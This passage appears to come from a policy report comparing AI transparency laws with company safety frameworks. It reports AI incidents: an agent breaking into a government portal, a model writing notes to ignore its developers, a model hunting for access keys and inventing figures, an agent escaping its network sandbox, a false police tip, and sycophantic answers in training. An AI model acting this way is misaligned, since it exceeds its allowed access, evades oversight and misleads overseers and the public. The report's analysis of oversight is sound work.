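The EU Code comes closer. Signatories commit to state-of-the-art evaluations and to "model elicitation", which the Code defines as technical work to enhance a model's capabilities so that tests can measure the full range it is likely to attain. Training a copy of a model for hacking would fit that definition. Signatories must also tell the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models, how they elicited each model's capabilities, so a company that only removed a model's refusals would have to disclose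 that.

SB 53 counts the computing used for the original training run together with any later fine-tuning, so a fine-tuned version of a covered model is also covered, even if the fine-tuning used little computing. Coverage of distilled models is less clear, because the law does not specify whether to count the computing used to train the larger model they were distilled from.

Even for a covered model, California requires a new report only when the developer releases a new model or a "substantially modified" version of an old one. Each developer explains in its framework how it decides which modifications are substantial. This gives developers about as much discretion as OpenAI has under its exemption for derivative models.

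The Code is stricter about updates. Before releasing a model, a signatory must assess the model's risks and write a Model Report for the AI Office. If further training materially changes what the model can do and undermines the case that its risks are acceptable, the signatory must repeat the assessment and update the report before releasing the new version. It must also run lighter tests at set points, which it can define by time or computing power.

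A signatory must send an updated report on its most capable models at least every six months. It can skip the update if the model has not changed, a more capable one is less than a month away, or the model counts as "similarly safe" to an earlier one. This partly restores the six-month trigger that Anthropic dropped from its RSP, although only the AI Office can tell whether an update is late.

### Outside review

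SB 53 requires a developer to describe in its framework its approach to using third parties. When it releases a model, it must also publish the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved in assessing it. A developer may lawfully report that none were involved. The rule still helps outsiders, because OpenAI's framework lets the company decide that outside testing is unnecessary, and SB 53 requires it to disclose the result of that decision for each covered model.

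According to the encyclopedia entry *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the EU Code requires independent outsiders to evaluate a model unless it is similarly safe to one that already complies, or the company cannot find a qualified evaluator. A company that relies on either exception must justify it to the AI Office. The second exception resembles OpenAI's condition that outside testing be "available and feasible", but the Code does not let a company skip testing merely because it considers the testing unwarranted.

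The Code also requires signatories to support research after release by giving an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to a model's most capable version on the market, to its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering) where available, and to the version with the fewest safeguards. The company may not retaliate against evaluators for publishing their findings if they follow certain rules, and it normally cannot delay publication by more than 30 business days. These requirements do not apply to models that count as similarly safe. They are the nearest legal counterpart to OpenAI's 2023 promise of "external research" access, and are much more specific.

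Neither SB 53 nor the EU Code requires an outside audit of whether a company follows its own framework, so Anthropic's roughly annual third-party compliance review remains voluntary. The Code's signatories must assess their own compliance at least once a year. California can penalise a company for breaking its framework, but relies partly on employees to reveal breaches. SB 53 protects staff who work on serious safety risks if they report violations to the Attorney General.

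### Informing governments

The EU's Model Reports give a government much more information than any developer promised in the frameworks compared here. A company must send the AI Office its report by the time the model goes on the market, with no redactions except those required by national security law. A company acting in good faith can take up to 15 more business days if it sends an interim report first.

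The full report includes every test result relevant to the risks, how the company scored the tests, and human scores for comparison where they exist. It also includes at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test. The company must report all this even if it thinks its safeguards are excellent, a case that Google's promise to inform governments does not cover.

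California has no equivalent, but it does require two kinds of confidential report to its Office of Emergency Services:

- Internal use. Large developers must summarise any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they set.
- Incidents. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. If it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police.

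The definition of an incident is narrow. A cyberattack by an AI agent might not qualify if it injured nobody and caused less than $1 billion in damage. It could still qualify if the model had deceived its developer to get around controls, in a way that materially increased the risk of a catastrophe.

The EU Code covers more incidents and sets shorter deadlines for the most urgent ones. Signatories have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm. New York will require reports within 72 hours, according to Pozza, Scott and White's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

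Suppose that a month after a release, users find a reliable way past a model's safeguards, but nobody has yet caused any harm. California law would probably not require an incident report. Under the EU Code, the company would have to update its Model Report if the discovery materially undermined its case that the risks were acceptable. It would have a "reasonable" time to finish the update and then five business days to give it to the AI Office.

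None of these duties replaces Anthropic's old promise to notify the US government when a model needed stronger safeguards. California may forward incident reports to federal agencies but does not have to. California and New York can also accept federal rules in place of their own incident-reporting rules, as the law firm Davis Polk notes of New York's law.

Congress has not passed an equivalent of SB 53. In June 2026 an executive order called for a "voluntary framework" under which the government could examine top models up to 30 days before their release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) concludes that the government has created a licensing system in practice. On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most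 advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

A company that has seen the government force a competitor's models off the market may not feel free to refuse access. What companies have formally agreed to is less clear, because the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework in early November, The Information reported. Federal officials may now see more of these models than any safety framework promised them, but outsiders cannot check the terms.

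### Publishing results

SB 53 has changed this kind of promise most. When a large developer releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, it must publish a transparency report that summarises its catastrophic risk assessments and their results. It can do this in a system card.

This duty replaces the promise to publish model cards that Anthropic removed from its RSP. It also covers more than OpenAI's promise to publish results for "major deployments", because a developer cannot avoid reporting on a new model by calling the release minor. Google's framework contains no promise to publish test results, so in its case the duty clearly benefits readers.

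California's law also lets companies redact only what they must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to obey other laws. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. "Trade secrets" is a broad category, but the law allows no reasons beyond those listed, while the lists in OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks are open-ended.

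But a summary can leave out a lot. SB 53 does not require a company to announce in advance what score it would consider worrying, or to publish the score an expert would get on the same test. It also does not require regular public reports on a company's overall risk. Anthropic has proposed a federal duty to publish such reports at least every six months, which would require its competitors to do roughly what it already does voluntarily.

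The EU requires developers to report far more detail, but less of it is made public. Signatories must publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. The AI Office may therefore have every relevant result for a model, including samples of its answers, while an independent researcher has only a high-level description.

The public cannot see California's confidential reports either, because SB 53 exempts them from the state's public records law. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services will publish an annual summary of incidents that does not identify the companies. The law does not require a similar summary of the reports on internal use.

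### The documents the law enforces

SB 53 requires a large developer to follow the framework it publishes under the law. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for each violation. Since the law applies only to companies with revenue above $500 million, a single penalty would be less than 0.2% of a year's revenue.

The Attorney General can also use older laws. In November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. The title page of the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair-competition and nuisance laws and does not mention SB 53. However, unfair-competition claims can rest on breaches of other statutes.

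Anthropic and OpenAI each use their compliance document, not their safety framework, as the framework that SB 53 requires. Most of the promises compared here are in the safety frameworks, Anthropic's RSP and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which the companies treat as voluntary.

Anthropic's *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025) introduced its Frontier Compliance Framework in December and said the law ensured that companies could not later quietly abandon their transparency commitments. Two months later, Anthropic removed a promise to notify the US government from its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) without mentioning the change. The law, SB 53, requires a company to publish a justification when it materially changes its framework, but Anthropic had designated the Frontier Compliance Framework, not the RSP, for that purpose.

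A court might count the RSP as a framework under SB 53, since the law defines a framework as documented protocols for managing catastrophic risk, and the RSP seems to fit that definition. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk, wherever it makes them. Anthropic could therefore break the law by falsely claiming to follow the RSP, even if it could lawfully change the policy.

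Anthropic explains on its Transparency Hub that the Frontier Compliance Framework covers cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, for which the RSP has no thresholds. Anthropic also moved its promise of security audits to that framework, in less detail.

Anthropic has withdrawn the earlier versions of its SB 53 framework, so readers can check only the current one, dated 24 July 2026. According to the changelog that Zhu reproduces, version 1.1 revised the risk tiers in all four of the framework's categories in March. Without the original, nobody outside the company can tell whether the tiers became easier or harder to reach. SB 53 requires a company to publish a modified framework but does not require it to keep the old one online. Anthropic does keep old versions of its voluntary policy, the RSP, online.

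OpenAI promises in its compliance document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to report incidents to the authorities within the legal deadlines. It also says it publishes details of its risk assessments when a covered model launches, without limiting this to "major" deployments. The document is weak on outside review, saying only that OpenAI "may solicit" input from external experts. OpenAI notes that its Preparedness Framework, unlike this document, does not depend on legal computing thresholds. A powerful model trained with less computing power than those thresholds could therefore fall under the voluntary Preparedness Framework alone.

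Both companies promise to publish a changelog with justifications within 30 days of a material update to their compliance documents. The EU Code also requires a changelog explaining how and why a framework has changed, and gives the AI Office access to each version within five business days. Zhu argues that these rules require the wrong thing, because a company can justify a revision in general terms without listing the promises it changed. Zhu proposes requiring companies to list every material change and say whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment.

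The table sets out the duties in California and the EU as of early December 2026, and what companies can still decide for themselves.

| Promise | Public reporting | Confidential reporting | No duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing fine-tuned and derivative models | California: summary of risk assessments for substantially modified models | EU: test results and elicitation methods, with updates after material changes | A fixed public timetable for retesting; in California, fine-tuning a model for misuse before testing it |
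| Seeking outside review | California: extent of third-party evaluators' involvement | EU: available reports from independent evaluators, or the reasons for not using any | Outside audits of whether a company follows its framework; public reviews of its reasoning |
| Informing governments | None specific to governments, though officials can read the published reports | California: incidents and risks from internal use. EU: unredacted frameworks, Model Reports and serious incidents | Telling the US federal government that a model has crossed a capability threshold |
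| Publishing results | California: summary of results at release. EU: summaries where necessary to assess or reduce risk | EU: all relevant results, with samples | Regular public reports on overall risk; worrying scores announced in advance; public notice of breaches |

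## How companies have published results and informed governments in practice

Since January 2026, California has required companies to publish a safety report with each new model. Earlier releases show how companies behaved when little besides their own promises required them to publish anything.

### Late and missing reports in 2025

Four releases in 2025 drew complaints because the developer published its safety report late or not at all. OpenAI calls these reports system cards, and Google and xAI call them model cards.

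| Model | Released | Report published | Delay | Promise in the framework then in force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's deep research | 2 February | 25 February | 23 days | A Scorecard, with no deadline |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March | 16 April | 22 days | None |
| OpenAI's GPT-4.1 | 14 April | No system card | – | A Scorecard, with no deadline |
| xAI's Grok 4 | 9 July | 20 August | 42 days | A draft framework that may not have covered Grok 4 |

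Deep research is an agent that searches the web and writes long reports. OpenAI wrote in the system card that it had finished its safety tests and internal reviews before the launch, so only the publication was late. OpenAI rated the agent medium risk in cybersecurity, a level none of its earlier models had reached. Goldman and Kahn note that OpenAI's policy at the time was not to release anything above medium. Paying customers therefore used the agent for three weeks before they could learn that it was at the highest risk level the policy allowed for release.

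OpenAI (2025) had still not published the card on 7 February, when it issued a progress report for the Paris summit. In the report, it wrote that it remained committed to its earlier summit pledges and listed "transparent reporting" among its safety work. The delay is awkward given that statement, but it is hard to call it a breach, because OpenAI had set no deadline for the Scorecard and the White House commitment to publish reports on significant new models had none either.

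OpenAI announced GPT-4.1 one day before it published version 2 of its Preparedness Framework (Goldman and Kahn give the same date for both). It said it had not published a system card for GPT-4.1 because the model was not a frontier model. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US advocacy group, told Goldman and Kahn that OpenAI and other companies were using technical definitions of "frontier" as an excuse not to publish evaluations of powerful new models. She also saw a pattern of companies launching models well before publishing the documentation they had promised, or without publishing it at all.

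A month after the release, OpenAI opened a public web page of safety test results, which it said it would update periodically. The page covers topics such as harmful content and attempts to get around a model's refusals. It does not cover the dangerous capabilities that the Preparedness Framework addresses, so it was only a partial substitute for a card.

Google said that its release of Gemini 2.5 Pro was "experimental" and that a model card would follow when the model became generally available. But within a week Google had opened the model to all users of its Gemini app, including those who paid nothing. The "experimental" label is much less convincing for a model the public can use than for a trial with a few hundred testers.

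In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking the pledge it had made at the AI Seoul Summit. The campaign group PauseAI organised the letter, and TIME reported it. Google replied that it was keeping its public commitments and that Gemini 2.5 had gone through rigorous safety checks. Companies that signed the Seoul pledge agreed to be open about how they assess and manage risk, but they didn't specifically agree to publish a report on launch day. The lawmakers therefore had a good argument that Google had violated the pledge's intent, but a weaker one that it had violated the wording.

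xAI took the longest. When it released Grok 4 without a model card, safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticised it publicly. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, responded that the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but xAI did not publish the results until August. Its draft framework of February 2025 applied only to models it had not yet begun to develop, so whether the draft covered Grok 4 depends on when work on the model started. xAI did miss one clear deadline. It had said in the draft that it planned to publish an updated version within three months, and it took six.

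### Releases in 2026

Since January, a six-week delay in publishing a system card, like Grok 4's, would break California law if the developer and the model were large enough to be covered. Publishing one promptly is therefore no longer good evidence that a company is keeping a voluntary promise.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026 and published a system card for it and Claude Mythos 5.2 the same month. The card included some unflattering material, such as a training episode in which Mythos gave the answer it thought its trainers expected instead of the one it believed was right (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Fable and Mythos 5.2: The System Card*, November 2026). Anthropic had removed the promise to publish model cards from its Responsible Scaling Policy nine months earlier, but it kept publishing them, as the law now requires.

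OpenAI described its current practice on 18 November in *Managing frontier AI risk*. According to a Japanese news report on the document, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), OpenAI publishes capability and safety results in a system card when it releases its most advanced models. This description avoids the phrase "major deployments", which version 2 of the Preparedness Framework uses without defining. The practice would still leave out a model like GPT-4.1 if OpenAI again decided that the model was not at the frontier.

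OpenAI has also published some information that version 2 did not require, such as its warning in August, before Astra's release, that the model might be Critical in cybersecurity. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on 18 August OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admitted that the company had not been monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face, because it had underestimated what the model could do.

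### What two scoring studies can show

Individual cases attract attention because something went wrong, so they are a poor guide to how companies generally behave. Two studies from 2025 tried to measure companies' behavior more systematically.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 AI companies on 100 indicators of how much they disclose. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in the 2024 edition to 40. IBM scored highest, at 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney scored lowest, at 14. The five members of the Frontier Model Forum that the index covers scored in the middle.

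The two editions are not directly comparable, because the researchers changed some of the indicators and added companies, including xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. The new companies explain only part of the 18-point fall, since without the two lowest scorers the 2025 average would still be about 45. The new indicators may explain more of it, because several cover subjects that companies disclose little about, such as how they acquire training data.

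The index also covers much more than the promises in safety frameworks. Companies disclosed least about their training data, their computing power, and how people use their models after release. A company could publish a thorough report on biological weapons risk and still score badly. The result is reasonable evidence that the industry became less open overall, but weak evidence that it published fewer safety evaluations.

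The other study, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored the 16 companies that had signed the eight commitments of 2023, using a detailed rubric based on those commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was slightly over 50%. For securing model weights, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

The researchers scored companies on what they had publicly disclosed. That method works for promises to publish, but it can miss private briefings to governments, because a company that briefs officials every month without announcing it looks the same as one that never does. The study also measured companies only once, so it can't show whether they were getting better or worse. OpenAI scored high in the same year that it released the system card for deep research late and released none for GPT-4.1, which suggests that a company can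 score well overall despite lapses on particular releases.

### The Medicare breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending broke into an Australian government website. After failing to get non-public data from one health agency, it turned to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a public portal run by Services Australia. It found a way to make the portal's server run its commands and retrieved both public and non-public data.

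Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament. The dates are in Australian time. The last entry comes from ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026).

| Date | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
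| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident internally | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's security staff find the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the vulnerability | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and national cybersecurity officials learn of the breach | 92 |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announces it | 97 |

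Albanese at first dated the breach to 18 July, which made OpenAI's delay look a month shorter than the documents show it was.

For up to 54 days, OpenAI apparently did not know that its agent had entered a government server. It found the incident in a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". A promise to report incidents would not have fixed this failure of monitoring. After recording the incident, OpenAI waited another 29 days before sending its email. That delay is harder to excuse, because by then it knew what its agent had done.

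The government was slow too, partly because OpenAI had written to an address for cybersecurity tips from the public. The email went unnoticed there for almost 36 hours, and word took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. Albanese complained about the wait and called the way OpenAI had delivered the notice "unacceptable". Government Services Minister Katy Gallagher said officials weren't confident they understood what the agent had done until OpenAI gave them a technical briefing on 22 September.

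OpenAI's choice was consistent with its *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* for reporting security flaws it finds in other people's systems. Under that policy, it generally follows the recipient's own procedure and prefers security email addresses. This is normal practice for a researcher who notices a flaw in someone's software, but it suits a case like this badly because OpenAI's own agent had already used the flaw to get in. OpenAI did explain in the email that a model had read internal files and created a small test file on the server. It also said it had found no evidence of access to patient records, and offered a briefing. But it presented the matter as a "security vulnerability", which may be why nobody treated it as urgent.

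The Preparedness Framework did not require OpenAI to tell Australia anything. The closest provision is in the company's compliance document, published three weeks before the breach. It says that after an incident OpenAI checks whether it has a legal duty to report, or whether "any other type of external outreach is advisable". When no law requires a report, OpenAI decides whether to contact anyone, and the document sets no time limit. The document covers internal models only in some cases, so it may not have applied to this agent.

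OpenAI apologised for the breach on 29 September. It explained that the breach had happened during training and involved an internal model without the safeguards of its public products, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026). A week later its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared before a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney. According to Dynamic Business' *What the OpenAI apology to parliament means for your business*, he conceded that OpenAI should have alerted the government sooner and outlined changes including immediate incident reporting. In the same article, the consultant Des Viranna objected that OpenAI had made these commitments only after the breach, when a parliament asked for them.

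### How OpenAI now discloses incidents

Viranna's criticism is fair about notifying governments, but OpenAI had already begun to change how it informs the public. Earlier in September, it confirmed that its agents were behind an incident on a German wiki. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* says that, according to Reuters, OpenAI's leadership had known about the incident for weeks. It also notes that the EU Code's reporting deadlines cover security breaches and serious harm, and that the incident fits neither category well.

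OpenAI published its new process on 16 September in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, together with six incident reports. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, describe how it works:

1. Any employee can flag a suspected incident.
2. OpenAI's safety and alignment teams review it and decide how much investigation it needs.
3. If the case is ready, OpenAI publishes a report within six business days. If it needs a minor investigation, the limit is 12.
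4. Complex cases, which will generally be those involving third parties, take longer.
5. Employees who want an incident disclosed but are overruled can take the matter to senior leadership.

OpenAI may publish an initial notice before it finishes investigating, and legal or security obligations can delay the details. Kai Chen, a research lead on its alignment team, told Fried and Sabin that the company was acting voluntarily because the industry had no explicit disclosure standards.

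The six reports were informative. In one report, an unreleased model in the Astra family had written instructions into its own summaries telling its later self to ignore messages from its developers. OpenAI found 27 such summaries. In another, a model had searched public code for other people's access keys and invented earnings figures when it couldn't get the real ones. But some of the incidents were old, and the earliest dated from October 2025, 11 months before OpenAI disclosed it.

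The Medicare breach was not among the six, although OpenAI had emailed Services Australia six days before. Holding it back was reasonable, because publishing could have drawn attackers to a portal the government had not yet secured. The tabled messages show that government staff worried that OpenAI might announce the breach before they were ready.

The new deadlines would have made little difference in that case. A breach of a government website involves a third party, so it would probably have gone onto the slower track, which has no fixed limit. Otherwise, the limit of 12 business days, counted from 12 August, would have ended on 28 August, about two weeks before the email. The deadlines also concern publication, and a government whose system an agent has entered needs a private warning much sooner than that.

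OpenAI had published 19 cases by mid-October, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (October 2026). Most dated from May or June.

In its November account of risk management, OpenAI extended this approach to any failure of its safeguards. According to 日本時事新聞's summary, OpenAI investigates such failures whether or not they caused harm, and discloses them externally where possible and appropriate. It also looks for incidents itself instead of waiting for employees to report them. If people inside the company disagree about whether to publish, the Safety Advisory Group decides. This commitment is broader than anything on incidents in the Preparedness Framework, but OpenAI still decides when disclosure is "possible and appropriate".

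The same account describes a much faster detection. On 20 September an agent in training exploited a badly configured network service to send questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring caught this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. Stopping the job still took two and a half hours. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. If it can now detect most incidents within minutes, the longest part of the Medicare delay should not recur, though faster detection does not ensure that OpenAI will tell the people affected quickly.

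### Anthropic and the Philadelphia police

Anthropic had a similar but smaller failure in July 2026, when Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The police had marked the tip as spam, so it probably did little harm, but they called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable" (*After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, Fortune, October 2026).

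Anthropic described the case publicly on 9 October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, along with other unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. It judged the overall impact to be minimal, but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

Anthropic's framework did not cover this incident. The promise to notify the US government, which Anthropic dropped in February, would not have covered it either, because it depended on a model's capabilities and this incident involved the actions of one of Anthropic's smaller models. A company can keep a promise about dangerous capabilities without telling a police department about a false murder tip.

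### Weaknesses in cryptography

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that unreleased models at each company had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, they said they had told the US government before telling the public. They did not name the algorithms and withheld their methods. Britain's cybersecurity agency, which had heard about the findings from the US government, confirmed that they were new and valid.

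In this case the companies gave a government early notice of a very important discovery, though no specific promise in their frameworks required it. Anthropic's commitment to policymakers covers only chemical and biological weapons, and OpenAI has no equivalent. The vaguer White House pledge on sharing information fits the discovery well, but neither company needed it as a reason to act.

They had stronger reasons. Both companies depend on this cryptography themselves and have brought forward their own switch to newer standards. Publishing first could have helped attackers, and concealing the discovery would have been very damaging if it had leaked. The US government had also shown in June that it could force a company to withdraw its models. The case shows the companies can inform a government before the public when the stakes are obvious. It is weaker evidence of whether they would volunteer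 a finding that reflected badly on their own safeguards.

### Whether practice followed the texts

OpenAI's lapses in publishing results came before it weakened its promise, so the weaker promise did not cause them. Under the Beta framework, OpenAI published its card for deep research late and did not publish one for GPT-4.1. Version 2 then limited the promise to "major deployments", which matched what OpenAI was already doing. Google published model cards without any promise in its framework, and Anthropic kept publishing system cards after deleting its promise.

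Informing governments seems even less connected to what the frameworks say. Anthropic deleted its promise to notify the US government in February 2026, then gave it early warning about cryptography later that year. OpenAI had no such promise when it was slow to inform Australia, or later when it informed the US government quickly. In each case, what the company had found and who would be embarrassed by it seem to explain its behavior better than the wording of its framework.

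The evidence therefore suggests that companies' practices changed mostly independently of the wording of their frameworks, and that scandals and new laws pushed companies to disclose more in 2026. This conclusion is better supported for publishing results than for informing governments, because Anthropic may have sent fewer routine notices about its models after February, and the public record of incidents would not show it. Federal officials could resolve this uncertainty by publishing how many notices they received before and after the change.

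## How outside assessment has worked in practice

In 2025, outsiders mostly tested models shortly before release. By late 2026, OpenAI was letting a few organisations work in its offices and study how it trained its models. Its safety framework required neither practice, since version 2 leaves outside testing largely to the company's discretion. The agreements assessors negotiated with OpenAI determined what they could see and publish.

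### Testing before release

In Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI said the outside testers of its o3 model included the US and British government institutes, METR, Pattern Labs, and Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers. OpenAI gave outside testers early versions of o3 as well as the final candidates for release.

METR still felt rushed when it tested OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, for which it had less time than for an earlier model, o1, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. METR expected that more effort would have produced higher scores, so its results probably understated what the models could do. OpenAI denied that it was compromising on safety. It released o3 on 16 April 2025, a day after publishing version 2 of its framework, so METR did this testing before OpenAI made its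 promises about outside testing conditional.

Assessors got deeper access to GPT-5 later that year. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes outside tests of cyberattacks, laboratory planning, deception and long tasks the model carries out alone. Organisations working on cybersecurity and biosafety tested versions with and without safeguards. Several others could read the model's chain of thought, which can reveal that a model is deliberately underperforming.

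OpenAI also invited biologists and other specialists to try their own scenarios on versions of GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent that answer any request. They scored how much the model would help an expert like themselves compared with a novice.

When outsiders lacked the equipment to repeat a test, OpenAI asked them to review its methods. In the gpt-oss study, reviewers spent several weeks on the evidence. Their recommendations changed the final fine-tuning process, even though METR never learned what result would have counted as High. OpenAI published which recommendations it adopted and why it rejected the rest.

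Even with good access, testing a nearly finished model can miss serious risks. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that some of the worst risks may arise while a company is using a model internally, long before release. Other risks depend as much on the company's monitoring and procedures as on the model. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes the main model behind that attack as an internal prototype that the company did not intend to release, so ordinary pre-release testing would not have covered it.

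### What the 2025 contracts allowed

OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, either directly or by subsidising their use of its models. It says payment never depends on the results, and some assessors decline it. All the assessors sign non-disclosure agreements.

OpenAI published excerpts from its contracts in November 2025. Under one, an assessor may publish its research only after OpenAI has reviewed and approved it in writing. Confidential information includes the terms of the contract and whatever the assessor produces with an unreleased model.

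OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and it lists reports by METR, Apollo and the security company Irregular that came out after such a review. But the excerpt does not limit OpenAI to those two grounds. An assessor who concluded that a model was too dangerous to release would have needed written permission to say so publicly, and might also have needed permission to disclose that requirement.

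Several developers gave METR broader access in early 2026. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each company provided its most capable internal models, with their raw chains of thought, and private information about how it used and monitored AI. METR designed the exercise to assess whole companies periodically, so it did not have to wait for a model release. Each company received a private report and decided which non-public information METR could include in the public one.

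### METR's investigation at OpenAI

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI let outsiders investigate while its own inquiry was still under way. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the terms. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another safety organisation, joined them under contract.

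METR's team spent six days at OpenAI. The original plan was for two, but OpenAI invited them back twice after they raised questions about the data and pointed out gaps. By the end they had about 1,300 transcripts, which OpenAI attested were unredacted. METR took no fee but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000.

OpenAI limited the investigation to events between 26 June and 13 July, which excluded the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. The investigators also had no mandate to examine earlier incidents during training, OpenAI's internal investigation or its planned remedies. They could not run the model responsible for most of the activity, which OpenAI said it had also closed to its own researchers. Because they could not read all the records in six days, they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, to analyse them.

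OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except a general description of the scope and terms. It limited the investigators to 30 direct quotations from the models' reasoning. Their private report had more than 100, and they paraphrased some of the others. At the front of the report, they stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they noted in the text. That statement is valuable because the investigators had seen the originals and could judge the redactions, which readers cannot do.

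In a footnote, Wijk and colleagues explain that METR depends on good relationships with AI companies. They knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents, and this affected some of their judgment calls during drafting and redaction, though they stand by their substantive conclusions. Few assessors are this candid, and the footnote shows how dependence can influence a report even without threats from the company.

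The investigators reached their own conclusions from original records, but they had much less independence in what they could look at and publish. They did not verify OpenAI's account of the incident. They had not seen OpenAI's report before publication, and checking its claims was outside their scope.

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR now also wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, and to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data.

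### The promise of "employee-like" access

On 12 September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to give independent evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's internal systems. Anthropic had already made a similar pledge. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) welcomed these promises but warned that they might not achieve much if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if companies gave little weight to the evaluators' findings.

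Ten days later OpenAI published its priorities and principles for outside assessors. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) describes an ambitious programme. OpenAI wants outsiders to examine its safety cases and check whether its teams followed the conditions in them. They would also check whether its training methods reward deception, and test its safeguards with "grey box" access, meaning partial knowledge of how a system works.

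OpenAI's plans for outside assessment went well beyond its framework, because checking whether teams followed a safety case's conditions would be a form of compliance audit.

The principles also give companies time to fix problems before assessors publish their findings, and let companies request redactions. A delay makes sense for a flaw in a safety filter, because attackers could use the details. It makes less sense when an assessor finds that a team ignored a condition in a safety case, because publishing that finding would seldom help an attacker and the company cannot undo what happened. Applying the same delay to both cases would give a company extra time to prepare its response to embarrassing news.

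### The embedded pilot

OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. The table combines OpenAI's descriptions, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), with the terms in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| Assessor | Subject | Access | Notable term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Selected models, training data, records of training changes, monitoring systems | It can publish what employees say only if OpenAI attests to it or Apollo confirms it independently |
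| Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging training by studying the inner workings of models | Models' internal activity | It reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some findings |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Versions of the model saved during training, transcripts, monitoring records | It sets its own priorities within that run |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's alignment tests detect deception and similar behaviour | A handful of models, selected tests, past transcripts, safety case documents | It cannot publish results about internal-only models |

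Among the outside assessments whose length and staffing are public, Apollo Research's is the largest. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six from Apollo working at OpenAI for four months. Transluce has six weeks, starting in early December, and Transluce and OpenAI have agreed that they intend to carry out a fuller assessment in early 2027.

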